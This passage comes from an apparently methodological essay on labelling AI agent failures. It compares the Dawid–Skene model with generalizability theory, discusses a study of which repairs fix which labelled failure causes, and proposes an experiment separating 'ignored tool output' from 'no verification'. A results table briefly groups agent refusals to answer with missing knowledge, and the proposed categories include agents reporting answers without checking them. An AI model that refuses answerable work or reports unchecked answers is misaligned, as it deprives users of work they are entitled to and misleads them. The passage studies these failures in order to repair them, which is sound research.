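Two explanations fit the concentrated table. In the first, 35 traces belong to A and 35 to B, and each annotator mistakes one category for the other 31% of the time. In the second, 60 traces fit both definitions equally, five clearly belong to A, and five clearly belong to B. The annotators label the clear traces correctly and choose between A and B at random for the rest. Both explanations predict 20 traces in AA, 15 in AB, 15 in BA and 20 in BB. The annotators make about 44 mistakes under the first explanation and none under the second, but the Dawid–Skene model allows only the first.

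A third annotator would not help, because the two histories also predict the same results for three annotators. With four, one history would predict two-against-two splits on about 19 of the 70 traces and the other on about 22, a difference that chance variation could easily hide. It would be simpler to ask the annotators whether both labels are acceptable, as VariErr's second round did with written explanations.

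Gruber and colleagues find the same assumption in methods that choose between cheap annotators and experts, which allow for varying accuracy but still treat disagreement as noise. They discuss an alternative that represents the true label as a distribution over categories. Multi-label coding is a smaller change, but the model would still assume that each yes/no question has one right answer.

### Generalizability theory

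Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, does not start by assigning a true category to each case. It divides the variation in scores according to its sources. If annotators answer yes (1) or no (0) to whether a failure mode applies, the answer for trace c by annotator a on occasion r is

X_car = μ + ν_c + ν_a + ν_ca + ν_r(ca)

Here μ is the overall average, ν_c is the effect of the trace, and ν_a is how readily the annotator uses the label in general. The interaction ν_ca is how the annotator consistently differs from the others on a particular trace, and ν_r(ca) is the variation when the same annotator labels the same trace again. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts this breakdown with classical test theory, which combines all error into a single term.

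In the concentrated table, the variance of the answers about category A is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Differences between traces account for 0.20 − 0.35² = 0.0775 of this, or 34%. The annotators use A equally often, so differences in how readily they use it contribute nothing, and the remaining 0.15 combines annotator-trace interaction and one-off changes in their answers. For C, differences between traces account for all of the variance. In the scattered table, they account for 56% of the variance for A and for B, and 52% for C.

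Relabelling can divide the remaining 0.15 into a one-off part and a stable interaction. If each annotator changes her answer about A on 6% of the traces, the one-off part is half that rate, 0.03, and the stable interaction is 0.12, which could come from perspective or from private rules. If she changes 30% of her answers, as often as the two annotators disagree with each other, there is no stable interaction. Without repeated labels, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from the random remainder, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes for benchmarks that use LLM judges.

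Researchers can add other sources of variation to the statistical model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) treats prompts and language models as separate factors when language models rate learners' writing. A team testing a taxonomy could include two versions of its codebook as a factor. If the wording changes which traces receive a label, the interaction between trace and codebook will be large.

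Generalizability theory is limited because it treats the average over all acceptable annotators as the result to estimate. If half of them answer yes and half answer no, all for defensible reasons, the average is 0.5, an answer none of them gave. The theory can show that the split is stable, but not whether the codebook or the annotators' values caused it.

### Does the category predict the repair?

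Testing repairs can sometimes show whether a distinction between failure categories is useful, which agreement tests cannot do. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) labelled the causes of agent failures before examining which repairs worked. They matched breaches of procedure with a skill (a reusable set of written instructions), execution and formatting failures with software that returns error messages and allows retries, and missing knowledge with a stronger model.

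| Labelled cause | Failures | Plain rerun | Skill | Error feedback | Larger budget | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of procedure | 53 | 9.4% | 20.8% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 37.7% |
| Execution, wrong target or answer format | 428 | 4.3% | 18.4% | 33.5% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Missing knowledge or refusal to answer | 267 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 65.5% |

Among the repairs that keep the original model, the skill works best on breaches of procedure and error feedback works best on execution failures. This is what one would expect if the categories distinguish failures that need different repairs. However, the skill's advantage over a plain rerun on breaches of procedure is only 11 successes to 5.

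The labels may also work partly because they indicate which benchmark a failure came from. All 53 breaches of procedure came from one benchmark, and all 267 failures in the last row came from another, which tests factual recall. In the two benchmarks with several kinds of cause, the labels slightly improved some predictions. Jin and colleagues conclude that the labels do not yet predict, independently of the benchmark, which intervention will help.

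Their label check shows why the purpose of a category matters. For 80 labels based on logged evidence, agreement on the exact cause was poor (κ = 0.33), but in 51 of the 63 cases with a determinable cause (81%), both labels led to the same kind of repair. A team that only wants to choose between these repairs can ignore many disputes about the exact cause. The 81% is a generous figure because it omits 17 undetermined cases and because chance agreement is easier with three kinds of repair than with eight causes. The check was also not very independent, since an author reviewed an LLM assistant's proposals and accepted all of them.

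The result of a repair also depends on the agent that carries it out. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) found that the repair that looks best with one model may be a poor choice for the deployed agent, even if that model is the agent's fine-tuned successor. Developers should therefore test repairs on the agent they intend to deploy.

### An experiment for two disputed categories

A team could test "ignored tool output" and "no verification" as follows:

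1. It collects 200 new failures from one agent, with complete records of what the agent received.
2. Four engineers and four people who approve releases, none of whom wrote the codebook, label every run independently. They can choose either category, both, neither or "cannot tell", and they relabel 40 runs a month later.
3. The team fixes the labels and writes two repairs. One makes the agent act on notices in tool results, and the other makes it check its answer before reporting it.
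4. It replays each run several times from the same step, with each repair and with a neutral instruction of similar length. Using the same step for all three avoids SymFail's problem of testing the location and the instruction together.
5. On fresh traces, the annotators compare the old codebook with one that has a rule for separating the two categories, using the switch described above.

Suppose the repairs have these success rates:

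| Label | Act on notices | Check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Ignored tool output" | 60% | 30% |
| "No verification" | 25% | 55% |

The label then helps the team choose a repair, which is a good reason to keep both categories. If acting on notices succeeded 60% of the time in both rows and checking succeeded 30% of the time in both, the team could choose the same repair for every run and would need another reason to keep the categories separate.

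The disputed runs need a separate analysis, because clear cases alone could produce the pattern in the table. If annotators accept both labels and both repairs work, the codebook should allow both. If they choose "cannot tell" less often when given a missing log, the traces were the problem. If engineers and release managers repeat their different answers even with full records and a clear rule, that is evidence that their perspectives differ. A run that neither repair can fix gives no reason to prefer one label over the other. In about 60% of Jin and colleagues' comparisons, no single repair succeeded.
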